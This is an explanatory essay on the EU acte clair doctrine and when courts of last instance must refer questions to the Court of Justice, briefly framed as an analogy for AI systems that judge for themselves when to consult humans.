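# The acte clair doctrine: when national courts may decide not to ask the EU Court of Justice, and what this shows about AI systems that judge for themselves when to ask humans

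## The duty to ask the EU Court of Justice, and why it exists

The acte clair doctrine is an exception to the duty of some national courts to ask the EU Court of Justice what EU law means. EU law applies in all 27 member states, and national judges mostly apply it, in ordinary disputes over customs bills, consumer loans, asylum claims and cancelled flights. When the meaning of an EU rule is unclear, a judge can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court, whose answer then applies in every member state. A court whose decision cannot be appealed must ask, unless the answer is so obvious that it leaves no scope for reasonable doubt. The Court of Justice adopted this exception, whose name is French for "clear act", in a 1982 judgment known as *CILFIT*, after the company that brought the case.

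Awkwardly, the court that must ask the question also decides whether the answer is obvious. This makes it a self-judged duty, meaning that the body bound by the duty decides whether its conditions are met. An AI system is in a similar position when its developers tell it to ask a human about unsettled questions of values but let it decide which questions are unsettled. Courts have worked under such a duty for more than four decades, and lawyers have argued about the results for most of that time.

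### From the national judge to Luxembourg and back

A reference (in full, a reference for a preliminary ruling) is a request that a national court sends to the Court of Justice in the middle of a case. The judge suspends the proceedings and writes an order setting out the facts, the relevant national law and the questions about EU law. The parties, the member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can then send in written observations. The Court gives the case to a panel, usually of three or five judges, and may hold a hearing. If the case raises a new point of law, an Advocate General publishes a reasoned proposal for the answer before the Court rules. The Advocate General is a member of the Court but does not vote on the judgment. The Court rules only on what the EU measure means or whether it is valid. The national court is responsible for finding the facts and applying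 the ruling to them, and after the ruling it resumes the case and decides it.

The dispute behind the Court of Justice's *Foto-Frost v Hauptzollamt Lübeck-Ost* (1987) gives an idea of the pace. Foto-Frost, a West German photographic wholesaler, had bought East German binoculars through dealers in Denmark and the United Kingdom. German customs let them in duty-free, then decided that duty was owed. The customs office thought it wrong to collect the money from a firm that had filled in its forms correctly, but it could not waive such a large sum alone, and the Commission refused a waiver in May 1983. Foto-Frost received a bill for about 64,000 marks in duty and 13,000 in tax, and challenged it in the Finance Court in Hamburg.

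The Hamburg judges doubted that the Commission's decision was valid. On 29 August 1985 they stayed the case and sent four questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which received their order on 18 October. The customs office, the Commission and the firm sent in observations. The Court held a hearing on 16 December 1986, the Advocate General gave his opinion on 19 May 1987, and the Court gave judgment on 22 October 1987, two years and four days after receiving the order. It found the Commission's decision invalid, against the Advocate General's advice, and the Hamburg judges could then annul the bill.

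The Court answers references somewhat faster today than it did two decades ago. The average time was 25 months in 2003 and 20.4 in 2005, according to Skouris in *The Court of Justice in 2005*. It was 17.2 months in 2024 and 16.9 in 2025, according to Gaudissart in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. An urgent procedure took 3.4 months on average in 2025, but the Court used it in only four cases that year. A national judge who refers a question, and the parties to the case, can therefore normally expect to wait well over a year.

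The number of new references has grown over the same period, from 221 in 2005 to 580 in 2025. The 2025 figure was the highest in five years, and references made up about 65% of all the Court's new cases. Single events can change these figures considerably. Italian courts sent 110 references in 2025, compared with 17 from French courts. Half of the Italian references came in February alone, and Gaudissart attributes most of that to a wave of disputes over which countries count as safe for the return of asylum seekers.

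The figure of 580 excludes another 65 requests from 2025 that went to the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice. Since 1 October 2024 the General Court has dealt with references that fall exclusively within six fields: value added tax, excise duties, the Customs Code, tariff classification, compensation for delayed or stranded passengers, and emissions trading. National judges still send every request to the Court of Justice, which passes on those in the six fields unless they also raise a separate question about, say, the treaties or fundamental rights. Of the 65, 24 concerned value added tax and 18 concerned passenger compensation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026), and supreme courts from 13 member states sent some of them. The duty to ask is the same in these fields as in any other.

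### Courts that may ask and courts that must

The duty comes from Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which older judgments cite as Article 177 or Article 234. Under its second paragraph, any court or tribunal of a member state "may" ask the Court of Justice a question if it considers that it needs the answer to give judgment. The third paragraph covers courts "against whose decisions there is no judicial remedy under national law", which "shall" bring the matter before the Court of Justice.

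Lenaerts (2026), the President of the Court of Justice, stresses in his lecture *A Constructive Dialogue* that neither a higher court nor a national rule of procedure can stop a lower court from referring a question to the Court. Even a constitutional court cannot do so. In 2021 the Romanian Constitutional Court refused to give effect to a Court of Justice ruling and told ordinary courts that they had no jurisdiction to test the national legislation at issue against EU law. The Court of Appeal in Craiova made a reference anyway, and the Court of Justice backed it.

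The "shall" applies to any court whose decision in the case at hand cannot be appealed, even if it is not a supreme court. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the referring judge was a local magistrate in Milan, hearing a dispute over an electricity bill of 1,925 lire, about three dollars at the time. The sum was too small for an appeal, and the Court of Justice treated the magistrate as a judge who had to refer. A senior court, by contrast, may have no duty to refer if its decision can still be challenged. In *Lyckeskog* (2002), a Swedish court of appeal asked whether it was a court of last instance, given that its judgments could reach the Swedish Supreme Court only if that court granted leave. The Court of Justice ruled that it was not, because the possibility of applying for leave is a remedy, even if most applications fail. The duty then falls on the supreme court that handles the application.

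That answer leaves a gap if the supreme court refuses leave to appeal without considering the EU question. Slovenia's Supreme Court had been granting leave according to how much a case mattered for national law, in particular for the consistency of its own case law, without checking whether it had to refer a question to the Court of Justice. In *KUBERA* (2024), as Lenaerts recounts, the Court of Justice accepted that member states may filter appeals but held that a supreme court remains a court of last instance while it is filtering, so it must consider the duty to refer before refusing leave.

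Most references come from lower courts. Courts have sent 14,699 references since the first in 1961, and roughly 65% came from courts that the Court of Justice does not list by name in its annual tables. Those it does name are mainly supreme and constitutional courts. The 65% is not the share of voluntary references, because it would include courts that had to ask, such as the Milan magistrate, and the tables do not separate cases in which an appeal was still open from cases in which it was not.

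### Why the last court has to ask

The treaty obliges only courts of last resort to refer questions, because their mistakes are harder to correct and spread further. If a lower court misreads an EU directive, the losing party can appeal, and if nobody appeals, the damage is usually confined to one case. No appeal remains when a supreme court misreads it, and the country's lower courts will tend to follow the misreading. After some years, the country has its own version of a rule that is supposed to be the same throughout the EU.

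The Court of Justice explained the purpose of the duty in *Hoffmann-La Roche AG v Centrafarm Vertriebsgesellschaft Pharmazeutischer Erzeugnisse mbH*, its judgment of 24 May 1977. Article 267 as a whole is meant to keep the interpretation of EU law uniform. Its third paragraph aims in particular to prevent a body of national case law that conflicts with EU law from developing in any member state. The Court repeated this concern 47 years later in *KUBERA*.

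In *Hoffmann-La Roche*, this purpose prevailed over the literal wording of the treaty. The drug company wanted an interim injunction against a trader, and the case had reached the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe, whose decision in such summary proceedings was final. Read literally, the treaty required that court to refer the question. The Court of Justice said the Karlsruhe court did not have to, provided that either party could start full proceedings, or insist on them, in which a court could look at the question again and refer it then. A provisional answer that another court can reopen does not build up into case law, so the danger that justifies the duty does not arise.

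The duty is meant to protect the state of the law in a whole country. A person who loses because a supreme court misread a directive is also wronged, but the Court did not design the duty to address that wrong. This is consistent with the parties' inability to compel a reference.

If the danger is a divergent line of case law, then it seems pointless to insist on a reference where no divergence could arise. It would be expensive too. Each reference holds up a case for about 17 months, and at the end of 2025 the Court of Justice had 772 of them pending. *CILFIT* therefore confirmed three exceptions, and Lenaerts is emphatic that there are only three:

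- **Irrelevance.** A court of last instance need not refer a question if the answer, whatever it might be, could not affect the outcome of the case.
- **Acte éclairé** ("clarified act"). It need not refer a point that the Court of Justice has already interpreted.
- **Acte clair.** It need not refer a point whose answer is so obvious that it leaves no scope for reasonable doubt, though it must first be convinced that the other last-instance courts of the EU and the Court of Justice would find the answer equally obvious.

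All three are permissions, so a court that qualifies for one may still refer. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a question mattered to a case, or whether the Court of Justice had already answered it. Checking whether an answer was beyond reasonable doubt is much harder, and most of the controversy is about that.

The Court of Justice also treats some answers as obvious. Its Rules of Procedure let it reply with a short order instead of a full judgment when the question repeats an earlier one, when the answer follows clearly from existing case law, or when the answer admits of no reasonable doubt. In 2025, about 12% of the reference cases it closed ended in such an order or in an order rejecting the request as plainly inadmissible. The published figure combines all these orders, so it doesn't show how many judges asked about something obvious, though some probably did.

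### Questions of validity

Everything so far concerns what EU rules mean. National courts have far less freedom when the complaint is that an EU measure is itself unlawful, as in the binoculars case.

The Hamburg judges first asked whether they could strike down the Commission's decision themselves. The wording of the treaty gave some support to the view that they could. It said only that lower courts "may" refer questions of validity, so presumably they could also decide them, and it did not expressly reserve the matter to the Court of Justice, as the older treaty on coal and steel had. Letting lower courts decide would also spare the Court of Justice a large number of requests. The Advocate General, G. F. Mancini, took these arguments seriously. He had found at least ten national judgments that accepted this view to some degree, seven of them without any reservation, and he admitted that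 he was apprehensive about how national courts would receive a contrary ruling.

The Court of Justice nevertheless ruled that no national court, high or low, has the power to declare an EU act invalid. Disagreements between courts about validity would threaten the unity of the EU legal order even more than disagreements about interpretation. The treaty already gave the Court the sole power to annul EU acts in direct actions, and it would be incoherent if a litigant could get the same result from a national court. The Court also considered itself better placed to decide, because the institution that adopted the act can appear before it to defend the act.

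The rule applies only to findings that an EU act is invalid. A court whose decision is open to appeal may examine a challenge to an EU act, find it unfounded and continue with the case, since the act then stays in force there as it does everywhere else. But it may not find the challenge justified and act on that by itself, because the same measure would then be void in Hamburg and valid in Copenhagen. The Court left open whether the rule might need qualifying in interim proceedings, where a judge may have to protect someone before an answer can arrive.

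*Foto-Frost* left open whether a national court must still refer when an EU act is obviously invalid. A Dutch court of last instance raised this question in *Gaston Schul* (C-461/03), a dispute over additional duty on a shipment of raw cane sugar from Brazil. The EU rule for calculating the duty closely resembled a rule for poultry meat that the Court of Justice had already declared invalid. The Dutch judges suspected that the sugar rule was invalid too, and asked whether they could decide this themselves. In its judgment of 6 December 2005, the Court refused to extend the *CILFIT* reasoning to questions of validity. It reasoned that two similar provisions can have different legal or factual settings, and that only the Court of Justice may decide that a flaw in one is also a flaw in the other. A last-instance court that thinks an EU act is invalid must therefore refer the question, even if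 the defect seems obvious, unless the Court of Justice has already declared that very act invalid. The Court then declared the sugar rule invalid as well.

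## The test for an obvious answer

A court of last instance has no duty to refer a question about the meaning of EU law, as opposed to its validity, if the answer is obvious. The treaty doesn't contain this exception. French judges developed the idea for a different purpose, and the Court of Justice did not take it up in 1963 but adopted a much stricter version in *CILFIT* in 1982.

### From Paris to Luxembourg

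In France, only the Minister for Foreign Affairs could interpret international treaties, and the courts were supposed to apply the minister's interpretation. Judges reasoned that a clear text needs no interpretation, so a court that found a treaty clear could apply it without asking the minister. Bobek (2021), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 15 April 2021*, describes this "acte clair theory" as a way the courts gained power from the executive.

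Maurice Lagrange, an Advocate General at the Court, proposed the same reasoning for European law in 1956 and again in *Da Costa* (1963). He argued that if a provision is perfectly clear, all that remains is to apply it, which is the national court's job. He conceded that the name "acte clair" was not very accurate and that people often misunderstood the theory. The Court did not adopt his proposal. It accepted only that an earlier ruling on a materially identical question can remove the purpose of the duty to refer, an exception now known as acte éclairé.

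From 1964, the French Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, nevertheless used acte clair to limit its own duty to refer questions, this time reducing the role of the Court of Justice.

The issue returned to the Court of Justice in a dispute over Italy's health inspection levy on wool from outside the European Community, the EU's predecessor. The importers objected that a Community regulation banned charges equivalent to customs duties on certain imported animal products. The Ministry of Health replied that the regulation did not cover wool, and that this was too obvious to need a reference. The importers answered that because the Italian Court of Cassation's decisions could not be appealed, that court had to refer any question of interpretation a party raised there.

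The Court of Cassation referred this very disagreement to the Court of Justice. As summarised in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Capotorti* (1982), it asked whether the treaty stopped a national court from assessing whether a question was justified, or made the duty to refer conditional, and if so within what limits.

Capotorti advised the Court to reject the French theory because he thought it rested on a mistake about how judges read laws. Petrić (2021), in *How to Make a Unicorn*, sums up his position as "no application without interpretation". A judge must work out what a provision means to tell whether it covers the case, so even finding a text clear requires interpreting it. If Capotorti was right, a supreme court that declares a text clear has already answered the question that the treaty obliged it to refer. An unqualified exception for clear texts would let any court escape that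 duty by declaring the text clear.

The Court gave judgment on 6 October 1982 and accepted most of the Ministry's argument. The Ministry had said that the answer left no room for doubt. The Court changed this to "reasonable doubt" and attached several conditions. Bobek presumes that the Court wanted to bring under control a practice that national courts had already adopted.

Commentators still disagree about whether the Court really accepted acte clair. Bobek treats the exception as a French transplant that never suited EU law. Petrić thinks that the Court in substance followed Capotorti, and he cites David Edward, a former judge of the Court, who also believed that it had rejected the doctrine and regretted that the name caught on. The conditions fit Petrić's account better, because clarity made interpretation unnecessary in the French theory, whereas under *CILFIT* a court may call the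 answer obvious only after a good deal of interpretation.

### The conditions, worked through on one word

Paragraphs 16 to 20 of the judgment set out the conditions, and a Lithuanian case helps show how they work. *Application of the Cilfit case-law by national courts or tribunals* (2019), a survey by the Court of Justice's research department, mentions a provision of EU law that had "and" in Lithuanian and "or" in every other language. The Lithuanian Supreme Court compared all the versions except the Hungarian and the Irish. Courts usually compare far fewer, and the survey suggests that the Lithuanian judges could compare so many because they had only one conjunction to check.

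Suppose the Lithuanian text of an EU regulation allows customs offices to withdraw a trader's licence if the trader's records are incomplete "and" its payments are late, while all the other language versions have "or". A Lithuanian trader with incomplete records that has always paid on time would keep its licence under the Lithuanian text but could lose it under the others.

The central condition, in paragraph 16, is that the national court must be sure that judges in the other member states and in Luxembourg would find the answer just as obvious. A judge in Vilnius who reads only the Lithuanian text will find it obvious that the trader keeps the licence, while a judge in Lisbon who reads only the Portuguese text will find the opposite obvious. A court's own certainty is therefore not enough. It does not have to ask its foreign colleagues, but it must form a belief about what they would think,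 and without that belief it must refer the question.

In paragraph 17 the Court told national judges to consider the characteristic features of EU law and the particular difficulties of interpreting it. This serves more as an introduction to the next three steps than as a separate step. When the Court summed up the test in paragraph 21, it told judges to consider also the risk that courts within the EU would reach different decisions. In the example, different decisions would mean that traders with identical faults keep their licences in Vilnius but lose them in Lisbon.

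Under paragraph 18, all the official versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so interpreting it involves comparing them. There were seven official languages in 1982, and there are 24 today. The comparison immediately shows that only the Lithuanian version has "and", but this does not quite decide the case. Van der Jeught (2025), in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law*, traces the Court's approach to a 1967 judgment about a Mr Van der Vecht, who lived in the Netherlands, worked in Belgium for a Dutch company, and was seriously injured when the bus to work crashed. The Dutch text of a social security regulation seemed to place him under Belgian insurance law, while the French, German and Italian texts pointed to Dutch law. The Court refused to read the Dutch text in isolation and relied on the other three. Since then it has read each provision in the light of all the versions and of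 the law's purpose and structure. The Lithuanian text therefore gets no priority on the ground that the trader and the judge are Lithuanian. The agreement of all the other versions counts heavily against it, but the purpose of the regulation could still favour "and".

Even if the language versions agreed, the court would still have to consider, under paragraph 19, that EU law has its own terminology and that a legal concept in an EU regulation need not mean what the same words mean in national law. The conjunction is not a technical term, but "late" might be. Lithuanian tax law could treat a payment as late from the day after it falls due, while the regulation might do so only after a formal reminder. A court that assumed the national meaning could misjudge the trader's record even if it read the conjunction correctly.

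Finally, under paragraph 20, the court must read the provision in context, considering EU law as a whole, its objectives, and its state of development when the provision applies. If the regulation exists to protect customs revenue from traders whose accounts nobody can check, incomplete records are a good reason to withdraw a licence even from a trader who pays on time, so "or" makes sense. But if another article reserves withdrawal for traders who have failed in several ways at once, "and" makes sense, and the other translations may share an error. The court would also have to check whether the legislature had since changed either provision.

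If everything points to "or", the Lithuanian court may treat that answer as obvious and decide against the trader without a reference, even though the Lithuanian text reads "and". If the context lends real support to "and", there is reasonable doubt and the court has to refer. Van der Jeught finds the first outcome unfair to people who trusted the law in their own language, and argues that they should not suffer for a mistranslation. The example also shows why the Court did not simply trust judges who felt sure. A judge who read only the Lithuanian text would have seen no sign of a problem.

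### Could any court pass it?

The most persistent critics of these conditions have been the Court's own Advocates General. Francis Jacobs criticised them in 1997 in *Wiener*, a customs case about whether certain women's garments were pyjamas. He wrote that reading every language version would often take national judges a disproportionate effort, and that the Court itself seldom did it. He also argued that if courts applied *CILFIT* strictly, every last-instance court would have to refer every question of Community law. In 2005 Christine Stix-Hackl called the language comparison a practically intolerable burden. The same year, in the sugar case *Gaston Schul*, Dámaso Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer said the test had been unviable from the start and was by then "preposterous".

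In *X and van Dijk* (2015), Nils Wahl wrote that a judge was about as likely to come across a "true" acte clair as a unicorn. He still suggested treating the conditions as a tool kit, and thought that a last-instance court should be legally entitled to decide alone if it was sure enough of its own reading to take the responsibility, and possibly the blame.

Petrić considers much of this criticism misplaced. In 1963, the Court had already said in *van Gend en Loos* that judges should read the treaty according to its spirit, general scheme and wording, and international law has a similar rule for treaties in general. Lawyers compare languages, look for technical meanings and consider context and purpose when they read any multilingual text. Edward thought *CILFIT* was just common sense. Petrić thinks the only requirement unique to the test is that judges must be convinced the answer would be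 equally obvious to other courts. He says that judges create an acte clair rather than find one, because they have to reason their way to a conclusion and justify it.

This is a good answer to anyone who finds the conditions strange, but a weaker one to Jacobs and Stix-Hackl, who complained about the amount of work. A supreme court with a full docket cannot compare 24 language versions in every case, even if comparing two is a normal part of interpretation.

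Bobek thought the conditions failed whether they were read as a checklist or as a tool kit. No judge could complete the checklist. A tool kit would let each judge pick whichever tools suited the result, and would leave no fixed standard for deciding later whether a court had broken the duty. He found that national courts hardly applied the conditions consistently, and he did not blame them for it. He predicted that if supreme courts began to follow *CILFIT* to the letter, the Court's caseload would grow by several orders of magnitude and the system would soon collapse.

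Bobek's main objection was that the exception did not mirror the purpose of the duty it limits, as he thought it should. In *Hoffmann-La Roche*, the Court said the duty was meant to prevent divergent case law, which is a concern about rules and about many cases. Under acte clair, however, a judge asks whether there is doubt about the right result in a single case, and much of the answer depends on the judge's state of mind.

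### Bobek's replacement

Bobek therefore asked the Court to replace the test. Under his proposal, a court of last instance would have to refer only when all of these conditions held:

- The case raises a general question about the interpretation of EU law, as opposed to its application.
- There is objectively more than one reasonably possible interpretation.
- The answer does not follow from the Court's existing case law, or the national court wants to depart from that case law.

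Bobek illustrated the difference between interpretation and application with an example from air travel. Airlines owe passengers no compensation for disruption caused by "extraordinary circumstances", which the Court defined years ago as events not inherent in an airline's normal activity and beyond its control. National courts still asked whether the term covered a collision with a bird, the closure of airspace after a volcanic eruption, an unruly passenger, and a tyre damaged by debris on the runway. Bobek thought that courts should settle such cases by applying the definition, and should not have to ask whether it also covers a deer or a naked man on the runway. A judge could test for generality by asking whether the question was likely to come up again, in the same court or before judges in other countries.

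Bobek meant the requirement of several possible interpretations to replace a feeling of uncertainty with something that others could see. In his words, the judge would move from "I do not know" to "these are the alternatives I have to choose from". If courts had already interpreted the same rule differently in final decisions, whether within one country or in several, the duty to refer would be strict. A disagreement between the lower courts in a single case would carry less weight, because one of them might have made a mistake. Supreme courts would not have to search for conflicting decisions abroad, but they could not ignore those that the parties showed them.

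In the licence example, this test would probably lead to a reference. The rule applies to traders throughout the EU, so the question is general. One text uses "and" and another, equally authentic, uses "or", so the court has to ask unless the context rules out one of the two readings. Bobek's test would therefore remove many references about particular facts, but make it harder to avoid a reference about a disputed rule.

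The governments that took part in the case disagreed about the need for change. Germany thought the *CILFIT* criteria had proved sound over time, and the European Commission saw no reason to revisit them either. France wanted to focus the duty to refer on important questions and on those likely to divide courts across the EU. Italy wanted the duty to be better balanced against the efficient conduct of trials.

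Bobek anticipated the objection that a narrower duty would mean giving up on uniform law. He replied that results had never been uniform in every individual case, and "no man can lose what he never had". He also admitted that the border between interpretation and application is not sharp. This is a real weakness, because his first condition depends on that border. Somebody also still has to decide whether an interpretation is "reasonably possible". Outsiders can check that decision more easily when there are conflicting judgments, but without them the last-instance court would again be assessing the strength of its own doubts.

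### What the Court did in 2021

Bobek's opportunity came in a case brought by two contractors who cleaned railway stations in Sardinia and wanted a higher price because their staff costs had risen. The Italian Council of State had already referred the matter once and received an answer in 2018. The contractors then raised further questions, and the Council of State asked whether it had to refer again. On 6 October 2021, exactly 39 years after *CILFIT*, fifteen judges of the Court of Justice replied in *Consorzio Italian Management and Catania Multiservizi SpA v Rete Ferroviaria Italiana SpA* that an earlier reference in the same case does not remove the duty to refer. One of the fifteen was Wahl, who was by then a judge of the Court.

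The Court did not adopt Bobek's test. It kept the three *CILFIT* exceptions and restated the conditions for acte clair, changing several of them.

| | *CILFIT* (1982) | *Consorzio* (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Who else would have to find the answer obvious | The courts of the other member states and the Court of Justice | The other courts of last instance and the Court of Justice |
| Language versions | Interpretation involves comparing them | No need to examine every version, but the court must consider differences it knows about, especially those that the parties point out and that prove to be real |
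| EU-specific terms, context, purpose and state of development | The court must consider them | Unchanged |
| Other possible readings | Not addressed | No reasonable doubt arises if none of them seems sufficiently plausible to the national court |
| Conflicting court decisions | A general risk to keep in mind | The court must be particularly vigilant once it learns of them, whether they come from one member state or several |
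| What has to be obvious | The correct application of EU law | The correct interpretation of EU law, at least in the French text |

The Court also introduced a duty to give reasons for not referring, which matters more for checking what courts do than for the test itself. It allowed a last-instance court not to refer a question that national procedural rules exclude, for example because a party raised it too late. Those rules must treat EU claims no worse than national ones and must not make EU rights practically impossible to use.

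Commentators disagree about how much the judgment changed the test. Broberg and Fenger's *If You Love Somebody Set Them Free* (2022) argues that the Court took a more pragmatic approach and eased the requirements for acte clair in important respects. Millet's *Cilfit Still Fits* (2022) argues that the Court made only minor clarifications, most of which raise new problems of interpretation and leave the outcome about as hard to predict as before. Millet worked for Bobek and helped draft his opinion, so he may have hoped for a bigger change. Petrić also thinks the judgment clarified the old test more than it changed it.

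The argument that *Consorzio* really relaxed the test is strongest for the language condition. Read literally, *CILFIT* required judges to compare every language version, and on that reading the Lithuanian Supreme Court had failed by leaving out Hungarian and Irish. Since *Consorzio*, no court has to do this. If the customs office's lawyer in the example shows the judges the English text, they must address the "or". If nobody mentions the English text and the judges read only the Lithuanian, they do not breach this condition, and the error may go unnoticed. Van der Jeught points out that the Court did not say how aware of a discrepancy a judge has to be, and that the parties now seem to bear most of the burden of finding one. Millet assumes that checking one or two foreign versions is enough.

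But those judges would still have to be convinced that other last-instance courts would find the answer equally obvious, and it is hard to see what could convince them if they had read only their own text. The Court kept this requirement almost unchanged. It left out the lower courts, which only slightly narrows the group whose views a judge has to imagine. Millet says the judgment leaves unclear whether disagreement among lower courts still counts. He also finds it odd that the Court mentioned only conflicts between courts, since a tax ministry's circular that reads the same rule differently can be just as good a reason for doubt.

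The sentence about other readings is a smaller concession than it first appears. A court can now acknowledge that a provision could bear another meaning, reject that meaning as implausible and still call its own answer obvious. But the test in *CILFIT* was always reasonable doubt, and a far-fetched alternative never created any. Millet believes that the Court in effect adopted Bobek's idea of "reasonably possible" interpretations, but it did so only in part. Bobek wanted the test to depend on whether such alternatives exist objectively, whereas the Court made it depend on whether they seem plausible "to the national court concerned" (translated from the French).

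On these points the judgment reduced the work a court must do before it may call an answer obvious, but left the required level of certainty roughly unchanged. Broberg and Fenger are right about the work, which a conscientious court can now finish. Millet is more accurate about the level of certainty, and the new instruction to be vigilant about conflicting decisions makes that level slightly harder to reach when such decisions come to light.

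The change from "application" to "interpretation" could matter more than any of the others. Broberg and Fenger conclude from it that a question is acte clair if the abstract meaning of the rule is clear, even when the court doubts how the rule applies to the facts. A supreme court that knew the definition of "extraordinary circumstances" could then decide the case of the deer on the runway itself, however unsure it was. That would remove a large class of questions from the duty to refer, much as Bobek had wanted. But the textual basis is thin. In French, the Court's answer refers to the correct interpretation of EU law. The English ruling, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *CJEU Case C-561/19 / Judgment* (2021), still has the 1982 wording, "correct application". A supreme court that wanted to rely on the change would first have to deal with this difference between the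 two language versions.

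## Who decides whether there is doubt

The court of last instance decides for itself whether an answer is obvious, however strict the test is. In *X and van Dijk* (2015), the Court of Justice gave such courts "sole responsibility" for deciding whether an answer leaves room for reasonable doubt. In *Consorzio* (2021), it repeated that they must make this assessment "independently and with all the requisite attention".

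### A duty that the court assesses for itself

This makes the duty self-judged, but it is still a duty. A lower court may choose not to refer, but a court of last instance breaches the treaty if it does not refer and none of the exceptions applies. That same court is the first to decide whether it has done so, and no other body takes part in that decision at the time.

A family doctor who must refer every patient to a specialist unless the diagnosis is obvious is in much the same position. The doctor can break the rule, and somebody may find out later, but at the time the referral depends on the doctor's own sense of how clear the case is. A doctor may fail to refer a patient out of laziness, but may also do so in good faith, because a doctor who is confidently wrong feels no doubt.

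The national court also controls nearly everything else about a reference. It judges whether the question matters to the case, decides when to ask, and writes the questions. The parties may not change the content of those questions, and the court may refer one that neither side has raised.

The parties can ask for a reference but cannot compel one. The treaty requires a court of last instance to refer when a question "is raised" before it, and the wool importers in *CILFIT* took this to mean that a litigant could trigger the duty by raising one. The Court of Justice disagreed. As Bobek explains, a party's argument about EU law does not oblige the court to consider that a question has been raised in the treaty's sense, because the procedure is a form of cooperation between courts and does not depend on the parties' initiative. In *Consorzio*, the Court reasoned that letting a party compel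 a reference could undermine judicial independence. In the case behind the Court's *Remling* judgment (2026), a man who claimed a right of residence repeated his request for a reference before the last court, which found the answer clear from existing case law and considered itself free to decide without a reference.

Bobek found it odd that the duty to refer under *CILFIT* depends mostly on doubts about one particular case, yet the parties to that case have no right to enforce that duty. In *Per Aspera ad Astra*, Hilpold (2026) thinks the procedure cannot overcome its structural limits as long as individuals have no right to a reference and the *CILFIT* criteria stay as they are.

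A request can still make a difference, because a lawyer can show the judges a conflicting foreign judgment or a language version that reads differently, and they cannot later say they did not know about it.

### Two judgments on the same day

On 9 September 2015, the Court of Justice gave two judgments on whether other courts' doubts count when a court of last instance has none. The two judgments seem to conflict.

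*X and van Dijk* concerned boatmen on the Rhine in dispute with the Dutch tax authorities. According to the Court of Justice's notice *Asuntos acumulados C-72/14 y C-197/14* (2015), the issue was the evidential value of an E 101 certificate, a form stating which country's social security system covers a worker. The court of appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch was unsure and referred a question to the Court of Justice. A very similar case was pending before the Dutch Supreme Court, which thought the answer was plain. The Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could treat the answer as obvious, and so decide the case without a referral, when a lower court in the same country had just referred the question.

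The Court of Justice replied that the lower court's reference did not by itself rule out an acte clair. The Supreme Court could decide alone, without waiting for the answer to the lower court's question. The Court of Justice accepted the risk of conflicting results. If the Supreme Court had ruled against Van Dijk and the Court of Justice had then answered in favour of X, two boatmen with the same kind of certificate would have been treated differently, and Van Dijk would have had no appeal left.

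The other judgment, *Ferreira da Silva e Brito*, arose from a case in Portugal. The claimants, employees of a former subsidiary of the airline TAP, relied on an EU directive that protects workers in a "transfer of a business", according to European Sources Online's *CJEU Case C-160/14*. The lower courts disagreed about whether there had been such a transfer. The Portuguese Supreme Court decided the question without a reference to the Court of Justice, and its reading breached the directive, as the legal blog EU Law Analysis notes. The employees then claimed damages from the state. Morais Leitão's *Breaching the duty to make a preliminary reference to the ECJ* (2015) reports that a Lisbon court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether the Supreme Court should have made a reference.

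The Court began from the same principle as in the Dutch case, that contradictory decisions by other courts are not conclusive. A court of last instance may reject the lower courts' interpretation and still consider its own reading obvious. But here the Supreme Court had to refer, because Portuguese case law on the concept was in conflict and the concept had also caused "a great deal of uncertainty" in many national courts, which had felt the need to refer questions about it.

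The rules in the two judgments are compatible. A lower court's doubt does not oblige a higher court to refer, nor do conflicting decisions within one country, but such conflicts combined with recurrent difficulty across the member states do. Bobek called this reconciliation possible. It has some support in *CILFIT*, where the Court of Justice told national judges to consider the courts of the *other* member states. On that reading, each supreme court would first resolve conflicts in its own country's case law, and would have to refer only if courts in other member states disagreed.

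He was not persuaded, because the duty exists to stop *any* member state from developing a body of case law that departs from EU law, and a country whose courts contradict each other already has that kind of problem. *Consorzio* has since made the geographical reading harder to defend, because it requires courts of last instance to be particularly vigilant about conflicting case law even when it all comes from one member state.

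The cases differ more deeply in who assessed whether the answer was obvious. The Court left that to the Dutch Supreme Court, but in the Portuguese case it decided for itself that the answer could not have been obvious. Bobek sees in this a confusion about whether "reasonable doubt" is a state of mind, which the national judge is best placed to assess, or a fact about the world, which the judge should sometimes have recognised. He also points out that the Court did not work through its own *CILFIT* conditions in either case.

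Timing explains more of this difference than geography does. The Dutch judges had not yet decided their case, so the Court could hand the assessment back to them. The Portuguese judges had already ruled, and the Lisbon court needed to know whether they had broken their duty to refer. It would not have helped to reply that this was a matter for the Portuguese Supreme Court. A court can therefore judge its own duty freely before it rules, but an outsider reviewing that decision later will go by visible signs of disagreement, not by how sure the judges felt. This does not fully answer Bobek, since a supreme court still can't tell in advance how many such signs are too many.

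In *Ferreira da Silva e Brito*, the Court measured a concept's difficulty by the references that other courts had made. Many references from several countries proved that the concept was hard, though a single reference from 's-Hertogenbosch was not proof of anything. This method also has a weakness, because courts that have doubts but don't refer them add nothing to the evidence. If most supreme courts declared a difficult concept obvious, there would be few references about it, and the concept would look easier than it is, at least until somebody compared the judgments.

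### Which signs of disagreement count

In *Intermodal Transports* (2005), a case about the customs classification of goods, a party pointed to a decision by another member state's customs authority, which had classified a similar product differently for another trader. The Court said that a national court must take particular care when faced with such a decision, but that the decision does not by itself prevent the court from finding its own classification obvious. One can distinguish this case from the two 2015 cases because the disagreement came from officials, not judges.

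*Association France Nature Environnement* (2016) set a much stricter test for a special situation, in which a national court wanted to keep some effects of a national measure temporarily in force although the measure was incompatible with EU law. Because that power is exceptional and threatens the primacy of EU law, the Court required the national court to make a reference if it had "the slightest doubt", and otherwise to show in detail that it had none. The amount of doubt a court of last instance may tolerate therefore depends partly on what it is about to do.

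| What the court of last instance knows | Effect on its duty |
|---|---|
| A party says the answer is doubtful and asks for a reference | None by itself |
| The provision can bear more than one reading | None by itself (*Consorzio*) |
| A lower court in the same country has already referred the question | None by itself, and no need to wait for the answer (*X and van Dijk*) |
| An authority in another member state applies the rule differently | Particular care (*Intermodal Transports*) |
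| Courts in one or more member states have diverging lines of case law | Particular vigilance (*Consorzio*) |
| National case law conflicts, and courts in various member states frequently have difficulty with the concept | The court must refer (*Ferreira da Silva e Brito*) |

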